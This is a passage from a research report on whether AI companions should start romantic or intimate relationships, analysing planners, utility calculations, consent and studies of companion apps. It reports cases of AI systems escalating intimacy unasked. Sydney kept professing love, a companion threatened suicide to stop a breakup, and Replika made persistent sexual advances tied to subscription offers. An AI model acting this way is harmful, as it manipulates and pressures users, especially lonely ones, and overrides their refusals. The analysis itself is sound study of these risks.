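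Cassell and Bickmore added two further threats: a topic that is too personal for the relationship, and one that comes out of the blue. Their example of the latter is an office mate who responds to a dramatic story about the subway by offering coffee. REA scored each thing it could say next for its threat to the user's face. In simplified notation, the score was:

threat = w₁ × max(d − F, 0) + w₂ × s + w₃ × (1 − c)

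Here d is how personal the topic is, from 0 to 1, and F is how personal the conversation has already become. The first term is zero if the topic is no more personal than the conversation already is. s depends on whether REA would be telling a story, asking a question or making a statement, and it drops to zero after enough turns. c is 1 if the remark connects with the current topic and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters.

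The numbers below are invented. They show the threat of asking "How much can you afford?" at three points in a conversation, with d = 0.7 and all weights set to 1.

| When REA asks | F | Too personal | Too early | Off topic | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As its opening line | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| After a little small talk and some questions about housing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
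| After more small talk and a return to housing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The planner then weighed this threat against REA's reasons for speaking. Each possible remark gained points, which Cassell and Bickmore call activation energy, if it served one of REA's goals, such as finding out the buyer's price range. It also gained points if it followed from the current topic or concerned something the user could see, such as the lab, and lost points if it threatened the user's face. When a question was still too personal, the planner passed some of the question's points to small talk that would bring REA and the user close enough for REA to ask it. REA then made the remark with the most points if its total was above a threshold. If no remark scored high enough, the planner lowered the threshold and tried again.

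In a sample conversation, REA began with small talk and used a remark about Boston to bring up housing. It asked some questions about housing, then returned to small talk for several turns, partly about the Media Lab, before steering back to housing and asking what the user could afford. With different weights, REA asked its questions in strict order of importance without any small talk, or rambled before getting to them.

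### What REA's planner could not notice

It is sensible to compare a step with the present state of the relationship, and a companion could do this to recognise that a declaration of love comes too soon. But REA's estimate of closeness could not fall when a user pulled back, as people do in the relationships described in section 1. It depended on the most personal topic so far, the number of topics covered and the number of turns taken. For much of the small talk, REA also continued whatever the user said, as long as there was some reply, so even "I'd rather not chat" could have brought it a step closer to the question about money.

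Cassell and Bickmore defend this by pointing out that a lot of human small talk works the same way, with the timing of replies mattering more than their content. That defence is fair for talk about the weather but fails for anything more intimate. If a companion tracked closeness as REA did, declaring love would make the conversation as personal as it could get, so a second declaration would no longer count as too personal, even if the first had upset the user.

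The planner also had no equivalent of LookOut's option to do nothing. When it was REA's turn, the threshold kept falling until a remark passed, unless no remaining remark made sense. A high threat to face made a remark less likely but never ruled it out. A companion with such a planner, choosing between a dull remark and a declaration of love, could still make the declaration if its designers had weighted romance heavily enough.

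REA also sought closeness so that it could acceptably ask a question about money, which served the sale. Svennevig had observed that friendly forms of politeness can change a relationship as well as reflect it, and Cassell and Bickmore built a program to use this effect. The same planner that keeps an agent from taking a step when closeness is low will also make the agent try to build closeness if it has a reason to take that step.

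### Small talk pleased some people and not others

To test REA, Cassell and Bickmore had 31 people, mostly students, pretend to look for an apartment in Boston. A hidden operator ran REA from scripts that matched the planner's output, so that speech recognition errors would not affect the results. REA talked only about housing with some participants and also made small talk with others. It then showed them two apartments, the second of which cost 50% more than they had said they could afford, though the price was negotiable.

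Participants who heard small talk thought REA more knowledgeable and better informed. Small talk raised extroverts' trust in REA to about the level of introverts' trust, which it hardly affected. Extroverts also felt that REA knew them better when it made small talk, while introverts felt the opposite. One participant said, "I come in and I shop and I get the hell out," but thought his wife would have enjoyed chatting.

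People who often took the initiative in the conversation found REA more engaging when it made small talk, while more passive people found it more engaging when it didn't. Cassell and Bickmore had expected the people who took the initiative to like REA less, because it often interrupted users and could not handle remarks they introduced themselves. Taking the initiative was unrelated to being an extrovert.

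Small talk had no significant effect on how much people were willing to pay for the second apartment. Cassell and Bickmore contrast strategies of this kind with no social talk, but the type of talk may matter too. In an experiment they cite (Moon, 1998), a computer exchanged increasingly intimate disclosures with users, who then found it more attractive and were more likely to buy a product from it.

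The differences between personality types need to be tested in a larger study. Dividing 31 people by personality and by version leaves about eight in each group, and some of the reported differences are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants also filled in the personality questionnaire after meeting REA, and conversations with small talk were longer (48 turns, compared with 36 without it). Still, the same chat could plausibly please one person and waste another's time. Cassell and Bickmore suggest that an agent could tell which kind of person it is talking to by asking four or five subtle questions.

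### Matching closeness and trying to increase it

REA had one short conversation with each participant. Bickmore later worked on relational agents, which he defines as programs designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with people. One was an exercise adviser for older adults. When researchers compared a relational agent with an equivalent one that kept to the task, users still liked, respected and trusted the relational agent more after four weeks, and were keener to keep working with it.

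A virtual exercise counsellor from 2012 estimated closeness in a way that avoids some of REA's problems. Its designers defined a relationship by what the user was willing to do with the agent, in this case which types of dialogue she would take part in. A user might be happy to report how far she had walked and to chat about the weather, but not to talk about her marriage. This kind of estimate can fall as well as rise, because people can become less willing to do something.

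The counsellor successfully adapted to the level of intimacy that users wanted. Its designers also tried to make it increase that intimacy over time, but did not succeed within the length of their studies. The result favours agents that follow the user's lead, but only for that counsellor and that period. It doesn't rule out agents drawing people closer than they intended. The counsellor dates from 2012 and used planned dialogue, so it had far fewer ways to do that than a companion running on a current language model, and its users had come for help with exercise.

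### The case for speaking first

An agent that always waits is most useful to people who find it easy to start a conversation. Someone who is lonely may want company and still not open the app, perhaps because they think they have nothing to say or have got out of the habit of talking. By Horvitz's reasoning, the agent should greet such a person even when it is far from sure that they want to talk, because its silence does them a lot of harm and an unwanted greeting does them little.

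Ring, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, tested this idea in an exploratory pilot study of an agent that gave isolated older adults social support. The agent relieved loneliness more when it started conversations than when it waited for users to start them. This is the most direct evidence here for letting a companion speak first, because the study compares the two approaches and measures an outcome that matters to users. But the agent spent only a week in the homes of 14 people, so a few participants having a good or bad week could have affected the result, and the pilot was too short to show whether the benefit would last once the agent was no longer new.

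People who are not lonely can hesitate too. One of Chen and colleagues' students said of the ordinary chatbot, "I really wasn't sure what to ask for", and others valued suggestions they would not have thought to request. Inexperience does not seem to explain this, since the benefit of the proactive assistant did not differ significantly with the students' skill in Python or how often they used AI tools. Similarly, a user may want to talk about a bereavement but not know how to begin, and an agent could make it easier by asking, "How have you been since the funeral?"

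The passive participants in REA's experiment, who rarely took the lead, were more engaged when REA left out the small talk. This is a reason for caution, because a quiet user may be waiting for an invitation or may prefer to be left alone, and the agent can't tell which from the silence. Designers of another home companion interviewed older adults, professional carers and psychologists, who included both being proactive and being non-intrusive among the social skills they listed. An agent can come close to doing both by greeting the user briefly and then letting them decide whether to continue.

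What the agent does after the greeting also matters. One project for isolated older adults planned an "always-on" agent that would use a camera and a motion sensor to notice when the user was there and start a conversation. Its designers wanted it to reduce isolation partly through activities that connected the user with friends, family and the local community. Related work in the same project also gave the agent a planner for advancing its own relationship with the user. These aims can conflict when, for example, the user has a free afternoon and the agent could suggest either ringing her sister or talking to it. Talking to the agent may strengthen their relationship more but reduce her isolation less.

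### Why a welcome greeting is not enough

An isolated person who wants company wants it before the agent speaks, and the students in the programming study had clear goals because the researchers set their tasks. Results from these users provide little evidence about whether an agent should propose a romance that the user did not have in mind.

A user who answers "good morning" every day for a month has given the agent no evidence about whether they want a romance. The user may even enjoy the greetings because nothing more is expected. A long record of friendly replies can justify another friendly message, or perhaps a slightly more personal question, but the agent would have to find out separately whether the user wanted a romance.

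This matters more when the user is lonely. Lonely users gain the most from an agent that speaks first, but they may also find it hardest to turn down a declaration of love, because refusing might seem to risk losing their only company that day. Ignoring a greeting carries no such risk, since the agent will probably greet them again the next day.

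## Asking first, consent and the rules an agent could follow

An agent can ask first to avoid making an unwelcome declaration of love. But unlike LookOut's offer to open a calendar, asking "Would you like us to be more than friends?" is itself a step in the relationship.

### Why people hint

People seldom put this question to each other so plainly. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, explain why with the example of a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer. A corrupt officer would take the money, and an honest one would arrest him. If the driver can only keep quiet or offer the money outright, he should keep quiet when the share of honest officers, q, is high enough:

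q > (ticket − bribe) / (arrest − bribe)

Suppose a driver could pay a $50 bribe to avoid a $200 ticket, but an arrest would cost him $2,000. If more than about 8% of officers are honest, he should say nothing rather than openly offer the bribe. Hinting that they might "take care of it here" gives him better odds than either. A corrupt officer will understand the hint, while an honest one can't prove what he meant and will just write the ticket.

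In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker describe the penalties for asking a friend to become a lover as emotional rather than legal. Friends and lovers expect different things of each other, and both people feel awkward when they turn out to have different relationships in mind.

Hints help even when both people understand them. In another example from Pinker and colleagues, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know what he meant. But Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she is naive, and Harry can wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal, so they can carry on as friends. If he had asked her to come up and have sex, each would know that the other knew, and know that the other knew that too, and so on without end. Pinker and colleagues call this common knowledge. Harry and Sally could then no longer pretend that nothing had happened, and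 Sally would feel that "he can't take it back".

An agent that asks plainly puts the user in Sally's position. If she says no, she will still be talking to something that has proposed a romance, even when she wants help with a tax return or wants to talk about her father. Some users can surely refuse easily, because they see a program as having no feelings to hurt. But one of Chen and Hiniker's participants kept swearing to her companion that she loved it, because it kept asking and would not accept her answer. Someone who feels obliged to reassure an agent in this way will not find it easy to refuse. Pinker and colleagues were theorising about conversations between people, so we don't know how many users would react like Sally.

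Hinting is a worse option than asking because it mainly protects the speaker, who can deny having meant anything, and an agent has no embarrassment to avoid. The user has to work out whether a remark was an overture and has nothing definite to refuse. Pinker and colleagues also describe a speaker who tests the listener with increasingly direct remarks. An agent that did this would escalate the relationship in steps too small for the user to object to.

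### The romance calculation

Under Horvitz's rule, asking can be a bad choice even when a needless question does less harm than a needless declaration. In the illustrative utilities below, G means the user wants a romance with the agent.

| What the agent does | User wants a romance (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Declares love (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.1 |
| Says nothing about it (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.8 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |
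| Asks first (D) | u(D,G) = 0.9 | u(D,¬G) = 0.3 |

Saying nothing has a utility of 0.8 even when the user wants a romance, because she can easily ask for one. Asking her has a utility of only 0.3 when she doesn't want one, because she has to refuse and then live with having refused. The next table gives the expected utilities at four probabilities that the user wants a romance.

| Probability p | Wait | Ask | Declare love |
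|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.33 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Waiting is the best option when p is below 0.8, and declaring love is best when p is above 0.8. Asking is never the best option, because it beats waiting only when p is above about 0.86, where declaring love is better still.

It takes a lot of evidence to reach a probability of 0.8 that a user wants a romance with the agent. If 5% of users want one, the odds that any given user does are 1 to 19, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A hint would therefore have to be 76 times as common among users who want a romance as among those who don't. Thanking the agent warmly or telling it about a divorce is much weaker evidence than that.

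Two of the numbers behind this result could reasonably be different. If the question bothered uninterested users less, so that u(D,¬G) was above 0.5, asking would be the best option for some probabilities around 0.8. If silence is worth only 0.4 to a shy user who wants a romance but could never bring herself to ask for one, asking is best when p is between about 0.55 and 0.67. But at a probability of 0.05, waiting is still much better in both cases. A company can also help shy users without having the agent ask anything. It can explain in the settings how to start a romance, since someone who finds it hard to say "I love you" to an agent may find it easier to tick a box.

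### When the agent creates the want

An agent can influence p, which this report has so far treated as a fact about the user for the agent to discover. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) opens with a blogger who fell in love with an AI system after hours of chatting without a break, though he had neither expected nor wished to. He wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked." An accurate estimate of his wish for a romance would have been close to zero on the first evening and high some weeks later, partly because of the agent.

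Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. A relationship can change both what a person wants and how they judge what they get, but developers usually treat preferences as stable and formed outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues also ask how people's choices can remain their own when the relationship keeps changing their preferences.

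This undermines the calculation above. Suppose an agent courts a user who has a 5% chance of wanting a romance, and a month later the chance is 85%. Declaring love is now worth 0.865 and waiting 0.815, so declaring it looks justified. But when the agent began courting her, leaving her alone was by far the best option. An agent that uses the later figure treats the effect of its own behaviour as evidence that the behaviour was welcome.

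Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed function R scores everything the agent does. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but will want to once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100. An agent that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

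The same thing can happen with courtship. Suppose a user values a friendly evening with the agent at 1 and an evening of being courted at −2. After the first evening of courtship, she comes to like it and values it at 3 from then on. The totals over five evenings depend on which of her valuations we use.

| Whose judgement counts | Five evenings of courtship | Five friendly evenings |
|---|---|---|
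| The user as she was at the start | −10 | 5 |
| The user as she is each evening | 10 | 5 |
| The user as she is at the end | 15 | 5 |

If the agent judges by how she feels each evening, courtship becomes the better option on the third. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and find faults in all of them. One that they propose allows an agent to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the agent had done nothing. Courtship fails this test because the user as she was at the start would be worse off. But the test is so strict that in many cases only doing nothing passes.

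Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can create a demand for companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmer versions showed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves. At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the colder ones. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. In a second trial, with only one conversation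 per person, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to this inclination a month later.

Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the difference in warmth must have caused the difference in demand. But they compared warm agents with cold ones, so part of the gap may come from the cold versions putting people off. They also asked about companionship in general rather than romance. Demand was highest for a moderately warm model rather than the warmest one, which suggests that an agent does not need to declare its love to make people want more of its company.

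Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would approve of. The numbers for courtship would also fit an agent that persuades a reluctant user to join a choir she ends up loving. To tell these cases apart, we need to know other things besides how the user's preferences changed, including whether she agreed to the influence.

### What consent requires

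Consent matters most when somebody else proposes the step. *Presupposition and Consent* (Ichikawa, 2020) argues that the word "consent" implies that an act happens at someone else's behest. On this view, a user who writes "be my boyfriend" is choosing a romance rather than consenting to one, and a person who accepts an invitation is also choosing rather than consenting. Most people use the word more loosely, to mean agreeing to what someone else proposes. In that looser sense, a user's consent to an agent's step is valid only if she knows what she is agreeing to, is capable of deciding, can refuse freely and can change her mind later.

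For her consent to be informed, she has to know at least that her partner is a program and that a company runs it. A claim to be human therefore invalidates her consent. A woman who says yes to a man she believes to be a surgeon in Leeds has not agreed to a romance with a program. A sign-up notice that all the characters are artificial does not fix this if the agent later convinces her that it is an exception. If the agent makes the claim after the romance has begun, her first yes may have been valid, but she can no longer make an informed decision about whether to continue.

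The same words can be harmless in fiction. A companion told one of Chen and Hiniker's participants about a good restaurant near where she was travelling, and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She found the place, knew that the companion had made up the trip, and still felt less lonely. Another participant's companion stepped outside the fiction when it told her that it "truly existed" and that this was "simply the truth". A user's understanding can also shift without any single lie. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who talked to the warmer versions came to believe more strongly, by about 5 points out of 100, that AI really is conscious. So the longer an agent courts someone, the more her idea of what she is consenting to may come from the agent.

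Capacity means being able to understand a decision and weigh it up. A child can't consent to a sexual romance, and an agent that sees only text can't be sure of anyone's age. An adult can temporarily lose capacity, for example when very drunk or during a manic episode. Most grieving people still have this capacity, but the week after a funeral is a bad time to propose a romance to them.

A user is free to refuse only if refusing doesn't make her lose anything she was entitled to keep. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. If she had then agreed to stay, her agreement would have meant little. Milder pressure also weakens consent. Agreeing to the fifth request is weaker evidence of willingness than agreeing to the first, and a user may not feel free to refuse if she thinks refusing would mean losing an agent that remembers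 a year of her life.

Finally, users have to be able to withdraw consent, and when they do, the agent has to change its behaviour as well as apologise. The participant whose companion threatened suicide had earlier told it to stop when it turned a dinner scene sexual. The companion apologised and then did it again.

### Acting when confident

The simplest of five rules an agent could follow is to declare love once it is more than 80% sure that the user wants a romance. A careful company could make a good case for this rule by setting the utilities from the user's point of view and estimating the probability before any courtship. It would then check its estimates by counting how many of the users the agent does not court start a romance themselves.

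People are not good at this kind of estimate. In *Flirting*, McDonald cites several studies in which men often took a woman's behaviour as flirtatious when she had not meant it that way. A model that learned from human writing may have the same bias. A company could reply that, unlike an individual, it can learn from millions of conversations and measure the bias.

But even a perfect estimate would help little. At a probability of 90%, a declaration is worth only 0.1 more than waiting, and users who are that likely to want a romance are also among the most likely to start one themselves. If the agent is wrong and the true probability is 5%, a declaration is worth 0.75 less than waiting. The rule therefore requires very reliable estimates for a small benefit.

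### Asking, in the form of an invitation

Asking is most appealing as an invitation. The blog post *Kukla on Sexual Negotiation (II)* (2019) describes the philosopher Quill Kukla's view that theorists focus too much on consent and too little on other ways of starting sex, such as invitations. An invitation makes clear that the other person would be welcome but leaves them free to decline. An agent could similarly say, "Some people like me to play a partner. You can switch that on in the settings, and if you don't, nothing changes." This is gentler than "Would you like us to be more than friends?" because the agent does not claim to want anything from the user.

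Bianchi (2022), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, objects that talk of invitations and proposals hides the imbalance between the person who initiates and the person who answers. That imbalance is large when a conversational agent initiates, because the agent can keep asking indefinitely and may have a record of everything the user has told it, and the company behind it may profit if the user agrees.

The company could reduce the pressure by making the invitation once, in its own name, at sign-up, before the user knows the persona. But then the agent would no longer be asking, and the rule would become one of standing permission.

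Asking is still useful once the user has raised the subject. If he writes "sometimes I wish you were my boyfriend", he may mean it or may be joking, and the agent can find out by asking whether he would like it to play that part. The question is also less intrusive than usual, because he brought up the possibility first.

### Matching the user

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions adjust their level of intimacy to the user's instead of always trying to raise it. They base this on social penetration theory's account of how people adjust to each other. If the user becomes more reserved, the agent does too, which spares her an awkward conversation about the relationship.

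The difficulty with matching is that small errors compound. McDonald describes flirting as a game in which people act as if they were already more intimate than they are. Someone who says "darling" to a new acquaintance presupposes a closeness that does not exist yet. If the listener lets it pass, both start to take that closeness for granted, and the next remark can presuppose a little more. People often let such remarks pass because they are co-operative in conversation.

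Suppose each of the agent's replies is 10% more intimate than the user's last message, and the user then matches the reply. If the conversation starts at level 1, after 20 exchanges it has reached

1 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

The agent took every step up and the user only followed, but no reply went far beyond the message before it, so someone reading the log would see the two growing closer together. Each level the user accepts becomes the starting point for the next, like a ratchet. Even if she is less willing and comes only halfway up each time, the level still reaches about 2.7. If the agent overshoots by just 2%, which could be an honest mistake, the conversation takes about 96 exchanges to reach the same level of 6.7.

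An agent can avoid ratcheting up intimacy by matching only what the user introduced. If the agent says "darling" first and the user says it back, her reply doesn't count as introducing it. The agent should also aim slightly below her level of intimacy, so that its errors make the conversation less intimate rather than more.

A second difficulty is that a user can be very personal without being romantic. An agent can therefore use matching to decide how warm to be with a friend, but not to determine whether the user wants a lover.

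### Standing permission

An adult user could decide in advance whether and how an agent may escalate the relationship. The best version of this rule would list steps such as pet names, declarations of love and sexual talk separately, and let the user switch each one on or off. The user would choose calmly, before any character had started to court them, and the agent would not have to guess what they wanted.

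However, her earlier decision could trap her. Carroll and colleagues warn of "reward lock-in", in which an agent holds people to what they wanted when it learned their preferences. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him even though he was miserable. A user may likewise long for a passionate lover but dislike having one. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants objected to her companion's constant sexual talk, it told her that their relationship had already reached that stage.

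A user's permission should allow the agent to escalate the relationship but never require it to, and her latest refusal should override any earlier permission. Asking her to renew her permission every few months is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because if the agent has kept her in a romance, she may renew it for that reason.

The agent's choice is harder when the earlier instruction was the refusal. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose a user asks an agent in January to stay a friend even if she later wants more, then asks it for a romance in March. If the agent has only been friendly since January, it has good reason to treat the March request as her own and to go along with it after reminding her of what she said. If it spent February flirting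 with her, it should keep to the January instruction.

### Letting the user lead

Under the last rule, the agent never introduces a relational step. It can still greet the user, be warm, follow up on what she has told it and respond when she takes a step herself, including by changing a setting. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the agent guessing how anyone feels.

The rule is worth having despite the objection that the agent will influence the user anyway. It stops the agent from adding proposals and declarations to whatever effect its company already has. An agent that is kind every evening may still make the user fall in love without ever saying anything romantic, but Carroll and colleagues' strictest test shows that avoiding all influence can mean doing nothing.

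A more serious problem is that an agent could get the user to take the first step. It could flirt, stop just short of a declaration and wait for her to make one. Under the rule, she would have gone first. A company that adopted this rule would therefore also have to review the conversation before the step and decide whether the agent had been trying to prompt it. This brings back some of the guesswork the rule was supposed to remove, though the company can do it afterwards, when it can read the whole conversation.

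### Should only users start romances?

Of the five rules, letting the user lead, with standing permission as one way of leading, seems the best for romance. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. An agent may start a romance only if the user probably wanted one before the agent began to court them.
2. Unless the user has asked, taken the first step or chosen a setting that plainly covers it, the agent has only hints to go on, and hints seldom make it probable enough.
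3. The agent can't settle the matter by asking, because the question does much of the harm that it was meant to prevent.
4. The agent can't settle it by courting the user and watching the response, because courtship can create the want.
5. Waiting costs users who want a romance little, because they can start one themselves.
6. Agents should therefore leave it to users to start romances.

The first premise is a moral claim, and someone who cares only about how users feel in the end will reject it. The second and fifth premises depend on the product. In an app where 60% of users came for romance, a hint less than three times as common among them as among other users would be enough to raise the probability that a user wants romance to 80%. The argument is therefore stronger for general assistants, where few users are likely to want a romance, than for companion apps.

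One objection to this rule is that it prevents spontaneity. Part of the pleasure of being courted is not having asked for it. The woman whose assistant thanked "my human partner" at the end of an essay was happy to say yes, and under this rule the assistant would never have written that line. This is a real loss, but we don't know how large. Chen and Hiniker interviewed only people who had had a romance with an agent, so their study could not include anyone who read a line like that and closed the app for good. Users who like surprises can also ask for them in advance and leave the timing and words to the agent, so the only surprise they would lose is the agent starting the romance unasked.

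Others will find the rule paternalistic, since adults turn down suitors all the time. But it restricts only the agent and leaves users free to start any romance they like. The objection is stronger against the fourth premise, because people also create the feelings they hope for when they court each other, and people don't think less of a marriage because one spouse was indifferent at first. However, a human suitor can court only a few people and usually risks being hurt, while a company can run the same courtship on millions of users and adjust it until it works. These differences call for more caution with agents, but they don't show that love that began this way is worthless. The premise is only that a yes at the end of a courtship can't show that the user wanted to be courted.

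Finally, some adults choose a product because they want an agent that takes the lead. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was drawn to the companion app Kindroid because it could make explicit images, which he could not get from the two other apps he had used. Someone like him shouldn't have to request every kiss, and the argument doesn't require it. A person who picks a product openly sold as a lover who makes the first move has started the romance by picking it. That choice covers the steps named in the product's description, until the person says stop. Someone who downloads an "AI friend" or opens a general assistant for help with an essay has made no such choice.

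## Intimacy that the agent starts

A rule that only users may start a romance would change little if agents rarely started one. Interviews, chat logs, app reviews and Reddit posts all contain cases in which agents did. It is hard to tell how common these cases are, because nearly everyone in these sources either had a romance with an agent or complained about one.

Intimacy also takes several forms, and a user may want one without the others. Emotional intimacy includes talk about feelings and private matters, and expressions of attachment such as "I'm always here for you". A declared romantic status is a claim about the relationship, such as that the user and the agent are a couple. Sexual content includes sexual talk, role-play and images. A widower may want to talk about his grief every evening without wanting a girlfriend. By contrast, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants would tell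 his companion briefly about his day and then ask to talk about sex. He said he did not really ask how she felt.

### Emotional closeness

Agents often bring themselves into the conversation when a user says something personal. A student in Chen and Hiniker's study asked her Replika companion whether she would die alone with her cats. It told her she would meet plenty of people and added, "you have me". She had asked for reassurance, and the companion also offered itself as someone to rely on. She said that after that remark it seemed less like a tool and more like a person.

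Another participant often complained to his companion that his family did not understand his autism. The companion reciprocated his disclosure with an invented past, replying that its own family had hated that it was autistic. He liked this reply, felt that the two of them could relate to each other, and thought the app was worth the $40 he paid.

A third participant, who used ChatGPT, mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was. It answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

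Users who go along with these replies commit themselves to different things. The student could accept the comfort and still meet people, which her companion later encouraged her to do. But the man who was tired of studying ended up asking the agent what was worrying it. If he took the worry seriously, he would have a reason to keep coming back even when he no longer wanted to.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, tried to count expressions of attachment by both users and chatbots. They collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, many of them members of a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model that ran ChatGPT, so the study is mainly evidence about a general assistant. A language model checked each message against 28 codes,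 such as "the user expresses romantic interest", and the researchers reviewed 20 messages per code by hand.

By this count, users referred to a friendship or partnership with the chatbot in 37,392 messages, and chatbots did so in 21,580. The difference is not evidence that users took the lead in friendship, because the model's labels for the chatbots' messages agreed with the researchers' own labels barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.03).

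### Who declares a romance

The woman whose romance began with a line of thanks at the end of an essay used Claude and Gemini. The essay was about a topic they had been discussing. Another participant, who used ChatGPT, said his companion sometimes flirted "on her own" before he had established a romance with her. On Character.AI, a persona took its user to a playground in a role-play and told her it wanted to spend the rest of its time with her, which she took as a kind of proposal.

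Agents have initiated intimacy with users for years. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. He tried to change the subject, but it kept telling him that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

Users make the first move too, and agents sometimes turn them down. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion on DeepSeek, a general assistant, that she loved it. It gently replied that she should love someone in the real world. She kept telling it how she felt, and it kept declining for three or four days, until she told it that its refusals were hurting her. It then agreed to be with her. Although she took every step, the case is still troubling because the agent gave in to her distress and gave her no better reason for accepting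 her than it had for refusing her.

Of the six participants who had a romance with a general assistant, at least two said the assistant made the first romantic move, and at least one participant made it herself. These numbers are too small to estimate a proportion. Chen and Hiniker saw chat excerpts from 13 of their 16 participants, but the participants chose nearly all of the excerpts, and some were describing romances that had begun more than a year before. A few had posted publicly about their relationships, so they may have been more committed than most users. People who remember a romance fondly may also remember the agent as having started it, because they prefer a story in which they were chosen.

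### Romance in the chat logs

Complete logs don't depend on people's memory. In Moore and colleagues' study, the labels for romance are also better than those for friendship. When the researchers checked messages by hand, the model's labels matched theirs on 19 of 20 chatbot messages and 16 of 20 user messages.

Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages and users in 24,678. One user contributed almost a third of the study's messages, but the difference remains when each user counts equally. On average, 9.1% of a chatbot's messages were romantic, compared with 5.8% of a user's. This suggests that chatbots did more than users to keep romances going. It doesn't show that they started them, since a user may declare her love once and then write "tell me more" while the chatbot keeps replying with endearments.

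Moore and colleagues also report that after a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. The 7.4 must be a ratio of odds. If the chatbots' romantic messages had been scattered at random through the logs, about 31% of three-message runs would have contained one, and 7.4 times 31% is more than 100%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability from 31% to about 77%.

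In this result, the chatbot follows the user's lead. The result probably overstates how strongly the chatbot reacted to any single message, because the baseline covers every conversation in the study, including those of users who mainly discussed physics or new inventions. A romantic message from the user is partly a sign that the conversation was already romantic, in which case the chatbot might have said something affectionate anyway.

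Moore and colleagues show the opposite sequence, in which the chatbot expresses romantic interest and the user follows, only as a shade of colour in a chart of every pair of codes. Even a precise number would not settle who started, because once two parties have exchanged endearments for an hour, each is following the other. A better test would be to find the first romantic message in each log and see who sent it. People would have to check those messages by hand, because a single wrong label early in a log would give the wrong answer.

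Moore and colleagues write in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. They probably used two thresholds. Their appendix gives the share of users who sent at least five such messages, which works out to 15 of 19. The other four would then have sent between one and four each, though some may have sent none, since 3 of the 12 user messages that the model labelled romantic in the hand-checked sample were mislabelled. The chatbot sent at least five romantic messages in only 14 of the logs, so at least one user repeatedly expressed an interest that the chatbot seldom or never returned.

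Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same relative point. This would matter to a company that trains its agent on engagement. But the romance may not have caused this, because a user who enjoys a conversation is likely both to say something affectionate and to keep talking.

In some of the summarized logs, ordinary work turned into romance. One user who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character, and fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters. Moore and colleagues don't say whether the user had asked for the letters, so we can't place this case on the scale in section 1. Another user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters.

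### Sexual advances on Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched Google Play reviews of Replika for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. They started with 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. They then used a language model to pick out 1,040 that seemed relevant. Two people read these and rejected 240, leaving 800.

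| What the reviewer complained of | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that persisted, often after objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| A safeguard that failed, such as a "friend" setting or a downvote | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
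| Role-play that became uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

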